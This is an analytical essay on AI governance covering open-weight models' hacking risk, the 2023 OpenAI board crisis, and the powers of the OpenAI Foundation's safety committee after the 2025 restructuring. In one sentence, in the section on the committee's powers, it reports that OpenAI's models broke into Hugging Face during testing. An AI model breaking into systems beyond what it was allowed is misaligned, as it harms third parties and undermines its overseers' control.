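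Nathan Lambert, a researcher and prominent supporter of open models, has partly changed his mind about their hacking risk. In early October he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Claude Mythos with open weights in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little had happened. A wave of serious vulnerabilities followed, which some called "Black October". By the end of the month, he still largely stood by his view but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

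His original test may have come too early. On Epoch AI's computer security index, GLM-5.3 scores 160 and the April version of Mythos scores 165. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to have come closer to matching Mythos. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) found Kimi about level with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Kimi's weights have been public only since 4 November. If open models at this level cause great harm, the evidence should begin to appear in 2027.

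### The fight over Chinese models in Washington

American labs have complained about distillation while Chinese companies offer similar products at lower prices, so the labs have both security and commercial reasons to object. TechRadar reports that the US State Department told its diplomats to raise the complaints with other governments.

But many American businesses and researchers depend on open models, including Chinese ones. In July 2026 the White House tried to satisfy both groups. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration backed open weights while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but that large-scale covert copying was unacceptable. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

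Kratsios's distinction allows the government to punish a company for how it trained a model without restricting open weights in general, but it does not address dangerous models trained honestly. The government's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models also leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web. A closed model may therefore get a government review for hacking risk, while an equally capable open model can be released some months later without one.

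### What a lab gains by waiting

Suppose a lab finishes a model with a dangerous new ability and keeps it off the market for a year. If open-weight developers are six months behind and making progress on their own, they will publish a model with the same ability, and fewer safeguards, halfway through that year. The delay gives the world six months to prepare. For the remaining six months, the lab loses sales even though the ability is already publicly available.

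AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. A lab can make good use of that time by giving a new model to security teams first.

Developers cannot distill a model until they can use it, so delaying a release also delays copying. Suppose open developers need six months to match a model they can query and ten months to match one they cannot. A lab that spends four extra months on safety work before release still gets six months of sales before an open equal appears, the same as if it had released immediately. If the followers needed six months either way, the lab would have only two months of sales and would have to recover its $3 billion at $1.5 billion a month instead of $500 million. The more the followers depend on distillation, the less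 sales time a lab loses by delaying. This calculation leaves out closed rivals, who may be only weeks behind and can take the customers first.

A short lag between closed and open-weight models also weakens the rules at closed labs, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI both consider other companies' releases when they judge their own. Once an equally capable open-weight model exists, both have grounds to relax the requirements for their own models.

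When open-weight models trail the best closed models by only a few months, coming first is less valuable, and in models of AI races a smaller prize gives labs less reason to rush. This helps only if the leader cannot turn a few months' advantage into a permanent one, for example by using its best model internally to build the next. The short lag also does little for a pact among closed labs, since developers outside it could reach the same level within months.

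## Why did the firing of OpenAI's chief executive not last?

Whether a lab holds back a dangerous model depends on who inside it has the power to insist on doing so. OpenAI had given final authority to the board of a nonprofit, and most of its directors had no financial stake in the business. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but four days later it agreed to take him back.

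### A business under a nonprofit

The nonprofit's purpose was to ensure that AGI would benefit all of humanity. Investors and staff could hold stakes in its for-profit arm, created in 2019, but their returns were capped. With a cap of 100 times, for example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that.

The nonprofit's board controlled the business. No shareholders could vote the directors out, and a majority of directors could remove any other director in writing, without a meeting or warning. The independent directors held no stake in OpenAI.

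Microsoft, the main investor, had no seat on the board and no vote. It has invested $13 billion since 2019, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its technology.

Even without a vote, Microsoft had some influence from the beginning. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026), a Chinese business magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, describes how researchers trained a larger language model partly to win over Bill Gates, who had doubts about the first investment. After the deal, some staff around Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, thought Microsoft had gained more access to the technology than Altman had told them.

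### How four directors became a majority

In early 2023 the board had nine members. Three, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, left during the year. That left Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

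Sutskever and the independent directors had four votes between them, which was enough to remove Altman on a board of six but would have been one short on a board of nine. Sutskever testified in October 2025, for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

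At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo to the directors in a disappearing email. He didn't tell Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

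### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Microsoft had received almost no warning. In a statement that OpenAI (2023) published that day, the board said it had removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no example. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. The board expected Brockman to stay at the company, but he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) lists three more departures that day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

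Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Fortune (2026) reports that when Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad". OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner answered that its destruction would be consistent with OpenAI's mission.

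The directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

Murati was meanwhile trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video site Twitch, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's report *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at the company.

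On Monday the staff circulated an open letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes. They told the directors that they might leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. The staff suggested Hurd as a possible new director, and his earlier departure had helped enable the dismissal.

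Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had three of the board's four votes. On 21 November they agreed to a deal that gave Altman and Brockman their jobs back but not their board seats. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers. At the Musk trial in 2026, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning. According to Luciano-Adams, these had included removing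 the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

### What was the real reason?

The board's short statement left room for other theories. Some people suspected the directors were alarmed by a new discovery, particularly after press reports about a secret project called Q*, which could supposedly do school mathematics. Others thought the cause was a power struggle between executives.

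The later testimony mostly supports the board's stated reason. Toner testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe him (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). She also described him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman told the jury that there had been misunderstandings but that he had not tried to deceive the board.

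The evidence the directors had in 2023 was weaker. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified to collecting evidence for about a year, but much of it was second-hand. In his deposition, he admitted that he had not checked Murati's accounts with several of the people they concerned. The memo accused Altman of lying about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, but Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through one. He had thought he knew at the time, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

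The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust. They found that the directors had not been reacting to money problems, to anything OpenAI had told investors or customers, to the speed of its work, or to fears that its products were unsafe or insecure.

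That finding counts heavily against the Q* theory, but safety still mattered to the dispute. Some of the information that Altman allegedly misstated was about safety reviews, and a board that cannot trust such information cannot oversee safety, even if every current product is harmless. McCauley testified that the directors' doubts about their oversight were growing just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, testified at the trial that if Altman had released a model without review and misled others about it, the board could not accept that conduct even if the model proved safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that their version of events was true.

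Personal conflict also played a part. Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, and Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023. But the board was hardly united. That same month, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director and at one point told Altman that he supported removing her. A few weeks later, he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

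WilmerHale's review deserves some weight, but Taylor and Summers, who hired the firm, owed their board seats to the deal that brought Altman back. Outsiders have only a summary of the findings. According to that summary, WilmerHale concluded that the old board's statement accurately gave its reasons and that the dismissal was within the board's broad discretion. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board may dismiss a chief executive without being forced to. The summary does not settle whether Altman had been candid.

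The witnesses had their own interests. Toner and McCauley were defending their decision, and Murati now runs a competing company. Musk, who owns a rival lab, brought the case and lost it in May 2026. Sutskever's criticism is harder to dismiss as self-serving because he would lose money if his testimony damaged OpenAI. He estimated his stake in the company at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

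The directors most likely fired Altman because they had stopped trusting him after many incidents, some of them about safety. Conflict among the executives then led to both the memo and the fourth vote to remove him.

### Why a lawful decision did not hold

The firing did not last because OpenAI could not operate without people and companies that the board did not control. The board had the legal power throughout, and nobody overruled it. As Altman pointed out at the trial, the outgoing directors had fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board.

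The directors could choose a chief executive, but they could not make engineers work for that person or stop Microsoft from hiring those who left. Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to the technology, so with most of OpenAI's staff it could have rebuilt much of the company under its own ownership. Nadella testified that he made the job offers to prevent OpenAI's collapse, which would also have put Microsoft's investment at risk.

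This offer greatly weakened Toner's argument about the mission. A nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its purpose, so they may sometimes be right to let its business fail. Sutskever said that he could imagine such a case in extreme circumstances, but that this was "definitely" not one. If OpenAI had been destroyed and its staff had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have continued much the same research under a board with no duty to OpenAI's mission, and the nonprofit would have lost control of that work.

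The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. At that price, an employee who owned 0.01% of the company had a stake worth $8.6 million, and the dismissal threatened the chance to sell some of it. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

Employees may have signed for the money, out of admiration for Altman, or because they believed that the board was wrecking a company whose mission they shared. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his own stake. All three motives favored signing, so nobody can tell from the signatures how much each one mattered.

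Each employee's best choice also depended on what colleagues would do. Leaving meant giving up a good job and perhaps a valuable stake if most colleagues stayed, but if most left, the stake would lose much of its value and there would be little reason to remain. Most people staying and most people leaving could both be stable outcomes, as in the middle range of the worked example of a race between two labs, so employees had to guess which outcome the others expected.

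Murati's signature and Microsoft's promise of jobs made employees seem more likely to leave than stay. According to 凤凰网科技, Toner later said that Murati had been watching which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the wind. Companies other than Microsoft also made resigning less risky. Fortune (2023) reported that Salesforce offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

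The 97% figure probably overstates how many people would have left. The signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and anyone who refused to sign would have stood out in a company of 770 people. Toner has claimed that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. But the directors could not find out how serious the threat to resign was without risking the company.

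The directors did little to win the staff over. According to WilmerHale, they had not expected the dismissal to destabilise OpenAI. Sutskever had expected the employees not to "feel strongly either way". McCauley and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup". The board still had not explained what Altman had done, so employees had little reason to reject that description.

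### Was the design weak, or did the board fail?

One lesson is that a board meant to protect a mission is weak when financial interests and staff oppose it. The Scientific American opinion piece *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* argued that the nonprofit's protection had failed to withstand "raw money power". Altman partly acknowledged this on a podcast in 2024, saying that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own.

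The other lesson is that this board handled the decision badly. WilmerHale found that it had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed, and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". The directors appointed Murati as interim chief executive, and she immediately worked to bring Altman back. They could have found out beforehand whether she would support them in public, and Sutskever had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time".

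Better preparation would surely have helped, but it might not have been enough. Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence against Altman better than almost anyone, yet both signed the letter. Murati still had concerns about how he led the company, but she signed because she thought OpenAI might fall apart. Publishing the evidence would not have removed that fear. In June 2026 she said the company probably would have fallen apart without her efforts to bring him back.

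The secrecy also resulted partly from the design. The directors depended on Altman and his executives for information, so an open investigation would have given him time to organise against it. Acting in secret avoided that risk, but the directors lost the chance to test their evidence and prepare their supporters. A board with its own investigators, and staff who could report to it safely, would have had better options.

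If the first lesson is right, changing who appoints the directors will do little by itself. The nonprofit that has controlled OpenAI's business since the 2025 restructuring could face a similar revolt, and so could directors chosen by Anthropic's trust. A board would be stronger if the company had several suppliers of computing power and enough cash to survive a crisis, and if many of its staff cared more about the mission than about the chief executive.

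Some of the pressures have grown since 2023. Investors recently valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale, so employees have far more to lose. But the company now has about 4,500 staff, and a rival would find it harder to promise them all jobs in a weekend.

If the second lesson is right, a more experienced board could use the same power successfully. It would document its concerns, hear the chief executive's side, agree on a successor and have an explanation ready for staff and investors. OpenAI's March 2024 reforms were mostly of this kind. The new board adopted governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The hotline could give directors evidence from many employees, whereas the old board had relied heavily on one executive.

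The new board also elected three directors with experience of running large organisations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. At the same time it returned Altman to the board, less than four months after he gave up his seat. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the directors who replaced the old board lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Directors who know how to run a large business may be better at dismissing a chief executive properly, but less inclined to do it over safety concerns.

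Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats within days, which also gives future directors a strong reason to hesitate before doing the same.

Both lessons are reasons to give boards narrower powers in addition to the power to dismiss the chief executive. A board that relies mainly on dismissal has to risk a revolt each time it wants to stop something. If it could delay a single model instead, employees would keep their leader and most of the value of their shares, so they would have much less reason to threaten to leave.

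## Who controls OpenAI now?

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group, although it probably owns less than a quarter of it. The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and a committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model. Stopping a release is a milder option than dismissing the chief executive, which the old board tried in November 2023.

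But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation's control has little practical effect unless some of those nine are willing to overrule a company they also direct.

### How the nonprofit kept control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and run all of OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would hold shares and pay for work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from advocacy groups, points out in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder. The nonprofit's shares were reportedly worth about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on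 which of two valuations one uses.

OpenAI wanted to change its structure so that it could raise more money. Under the structure it had used since 2019, investors held capped claims on profits instead of ordinary shares. Many potential investors declined to invest because of this, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to California's attorney general that May. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. OpenAI argued that if it could not keep up with Google and Meta, AGI would be built by companies with no charitable mission.

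Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI could not restructure without satisfying both Delaware, where its nonprofit is registered, and California, where the nonprofit has its headquarters. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that giving up control would violate the directors' duty to the people the nonprofit exists to serve.

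On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI also credited its conversations with civic leaders. In a letter to California ten days after the announcement, OpenAI said the petitioners were wrong to complain that the nonprofit would lose all control over OpenAI's main work. The complaint was wrong by then, but the petitioners had made it on 9 April, when OpenAI's published plan still had the nonprofit losing that control.

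The May plan did not guarantee that the mission would come first, as it had under the 2019 structure. Directors of an ordinary PBC balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain objected that the new directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless OpenAI wrote one into the PBC's charter. The final deal, completed on 28 October 2025, added that duty to the charter only for safety and security. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions and would not oppose the plan in court.

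### What the Foundation owns and what it gave up

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes at closing. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at an $852 billion valuation. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake would have fallen to 22.3%. The same arithmetic gives the other figures below, assuming Microsoft bought none of the new shares.

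| Holder | October 2025 | After March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, about $130 billion | 22.3%, about $190 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27%, or $135 billion | About 23.1%, or $197 billion |
| Staff, former staff and other investors | 47% | About 54.6% |

Altman reportedly took no shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

The deal abolished the profit caps, so investors and staff now hold ordinary shares whose value can rise without limit. The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps in exchange for a larger stake than the roughly 2% it had reportedly held before.

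Whether that was a fair trade depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had entitled investors and staff to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI ended up worth exactly that, the nonprofit would have had almost nothing under the old terms, while a 26% stake would be worth $260 billion. If OpenAI ended up worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have had about $9 trillion under the old terms, compared with $2.6 trillion under the new ones. On these invented figures, the new terms leave the nonprofit better off only if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $1.35 trillion.

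Critics think the nonprofit sold for too little, because OpenAI's mission is about the extraordinary case in which AGI transforms the economy. Transformer reports Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had asked both officials to reject an earlier version of the deal, in which OpenAI promised the nonprofit a stake of more than $100 billion.

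OpenAI answers that the Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. The warrant would restore part of the claim the Foundation lost on the gains from an extraordinary success. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant could bring or published the old caps in full, so outsiders can't work out whether the exchange was fair. Delaware did hire an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal before deciding not to object.

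Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed. But a delay of a few months should have little effect on a 15-year target, and the Foundation's ordinary shares probably give it a stronger incentive to favor speed. If halting a model reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $9.5 billion.

OpenAI once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's licence. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, no longer has any special right over AGI beyond its powers over directors and safety.

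### Who chooses the directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through the size of its stake. The main terms are in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). As long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, only its board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or most of its assets, or create new shares that vote on directors. So selling more ordinary shares, as in March 2026, dilutes the Foundation's financial stake but not its power to appoint directors.

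The other shareholders' one way to interfere with the Foundation's control is to remove directors, which OpenAI Group's charter allows by a two-thirds vote of shareholders. They cannot remove more than a third of the board, or three of the nine directors, in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation holds 22.3%, a removal it opposed would need nearly 86% of the remaining votes. Microsoft could block such a removal, because shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation hold only about 55% of the votes. If a removal succeeded, the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

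The Foundation is thus well protected against investors, but it is much less independent of the company's own leadership. In late 2025 every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain observes that if the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares mostly strengthen those directors against big shareholders such as Microsoft.

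OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. The overlap has a practical benefit, since directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing, and the board that dismissed Altman in 2023 had depended on his executives for its information. But the memorandum already lets the safety committee's chair attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings and receive the same papers as its directors. The Foundation could have given more of its directors that access without also putting them on OpenAI Group's board.

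The attorneys general required a second Foundation director to be off OpenAI Group's board within a year of the deal. By early September 2026, OpenAI had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but it appointed each of them to both boards.

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and safety committee, but would be only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in any evaluation of models.

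Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's version of the requirement, which calls for two directors who do not serve on both boards. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano would not count, and one of the longer-serving directors would have to give up a seat on the company's board. The Foundation linked the appointment to the agreements with the two states but did not claim that the appointment fulfilled the commitment.

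Christiano is unlikely to defer to the company. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports his view that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But he has only one of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board.

A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent, meaning that they do not work for the company and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. OpenAI Group's board decides for itself who qualifies. Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties for six of the nine:

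- Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- Vélez and Vince run Nubank and the bank BNY, both of which buy from OpenAI.

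If all these ties disqualified a director, only three of the nine would be independent. That is a strict standard, since almost any large company now buys AI from someone. A bank's chief executive would be very unlikely to act against the public interest to get a better price on ChatGPT. But Taylor's own company depends much more directly on the models that the board might have to hold back.

### When safety comes before profit

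On "safety and security issues", OpenAI Group's charter allows directors to consider only the mission, and the memorandum expressly forbids them from considering shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, such as prices, lobbying or buying chips, they have the usual balancing duty of a PBC.

A lot depends on the distinction between safety and commercial decisions, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets that distinction. Releasing a model that could help build a weapon is clearly a safety issue. A military contract or the decision to train a much larger model could count as either. A director who wanted to take financial interests into account would have a reason to call such a decision commercial.

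The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the main power over safety and security. The board created it in May 2024 to make recommendations, and Altman was one of its members (OpenAI, 2024). It now oversees safety in the development and release of models. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, and Kolter has testified that it has formally requested delays.

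The memorandum mentions halting releases but no other activity. Whether the committee can also stop a training run or a risky internal test depends on the terms of the approval right, which are in the unpublished contract and an unpublished board resolution of September 2024. This could matter a great deal, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any release.

### How the committee could stop a release

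Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that passes every threshold in its safety framework. Altman has approved its release for next week, but the committee wants to stop it.

The committee acts first, and the memorandum lets it halt even a release that the thresholds would permit. Its members may consider only the mission, so they cannot weigh lost sales. If they vote to halt the release, the contract requires OpenAI Group to hold the model back.

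Altman can then offer more safeguards and ask the committee to reconsider. He can also complain to OpenAI Group's board, but the memorandum doesn't give that board the power to overrule the committee. Like the committee, the board's directors may consider only the mission on this question.

The Foundation's full board is in a stronger position. A board can normally change its own committees, so six of the eleven directors could probably replace the committee's members, or leave Kolter as chair and add enough new members to outvote him. The memorandum requires notice to California before any material change in the committee's authority, but not before a change in its membership. The chair cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, so a replacement for Kolter would currently have to be Christiano, a new director, or a director who gives up their seat on the Group board.

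Directors who reversed a halt to protect revenue would violate their duty to the mission, and either attorney general could take them to court. Proving the violation would be difficult because the directors could claim they had honestly judged the model safe, or that releasing it served humanity better than holding it back.

If Altman defied the committee and released the model, the Foundation could sue OpenAI Group for breaking the contract. It could also replace OpenAI Group's directors with people willing to dismiss him. Kolter and Christiano would need four of the nine directors who serve on both boards to join them, and those four might be voting to remove their own colleagues. California could bring its own case in the San Francisco Superior Court, which has jurisdiction over disputes about the memorandum. Courts usually take longer than a week to rule, but OpenAI can withdraw a closed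 model after release.

Investors have no legal means of reversing a halt. They do not elect the Foundation's directors, and if they removed any of OpenAI Group's directors, the Foundation would choose the replacements. Microsoft and the staff could still apply pressure, as they did in 2023, but they would probably apply less over the delay of one model.

The committee can't stop a danger it doesn't know about. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs staff to help them oversee the company. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the business as the part that "ensures safety". The Foundation could easily fix a shortage of staff, because the memorandum obliges OpenAI Group to provide the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the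 two disagree. If the committee lacks investigators, that is mostly because the Foundation has not insisted on them.

### Who can enforce the deal?

The elected attorneys general of Delaware and California can oversee OpenAI. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Members of the OpenAI Foundation's board must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior executives of OpenAI Group must be available every quarter.

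The Foundation must also give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of the following:

- a change of control at OpenAI Group
- a change to OpenAI Group's mission
- a loss of its sole right to appoint directors, or a material cut in its other Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and the notice does not count as filed until it includes all the required information. But California cannot veto the proposal, so if Bonta or a successor disliked it, they would have the 21 days to negotiate or prepare a lawsuit.

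According to Not For Private Gain, the deal could produce more supervision in practice than the old structure did, even though the nonprofit now controls less. The attorneys general already had a general power over the charity, and now they also have specific promises to check. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Frazier's doubts about whether such officials have the means and the will to act still apply.

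Outsiders can check very little about whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain marked many of them only "presumed compliant" because the relevant contracts and meetings are secret. It marked the duty to put the mission first on safety issues as potentially broken, citing the Hugging Face accident. The accident is good evidence of poor safeguards, but it does not establish that the directors put money first. OpenAI's first annual public report on its mission is supposed to provide more information, but it had not appeared by early September.

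OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its principles, includes an unusual commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This commitment may not be legally binding. The attorneys general required OpenAI Group to publish the Charter, but according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI would have to write the commitment into the company's certificate of incorporation to make it binding, and it has not done so.

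Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, called the new structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". That claim is reasonable when OpenAI is compared with an ordinary listed company, whose safety staff have no outside charity to appeal to. The critics mostly compare the new structure with OpenAI's earlier one, in which the nonprofit managed the whole business and the mission came first in every decision. The nonprofit clearly has less power than it did then, and even the coalition's relatively favourable account of the deal shows this.

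### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, asked a court to undo the change. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. He wanted Altman removed from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also sought damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, which The Decoder (2026) put at $134 billion and Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, put at $150 billion.

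OpenAI replied that it could never have paid for advanced AI as a traditional nonprofit, and that Musk himself had supported commercial structures while he was there. It also argued that he had sued too late because any harm had happened before 2021, The American Bazaar reports.

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland found after about two hours that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

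The jury never decided whether anyone had misused the charity, so the verdict does not establish whether OpenAI's changes were lawful. It mainly makes the attorneys general more important. California had already refused Musk's request for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. Musk, a co-founder who gave $38 million, could not get a court to answer the question, so an ordinary member of the public has very little chance of doing so.

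### Why OpenAI has not listed its shares

If OpenAI listed on a stock market, more people could challenge its directors, because shareholders would need only $2 million of shares to sue over the mission, down from about $17 billion at the March valuation. Most investors who sued would probably want more profit, but a few wealthy people worried about safety could sue too.

Altman said in an interview on 11 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He explained that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also gave this as a reason for OpenAI's complicated structure, saying the company has to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

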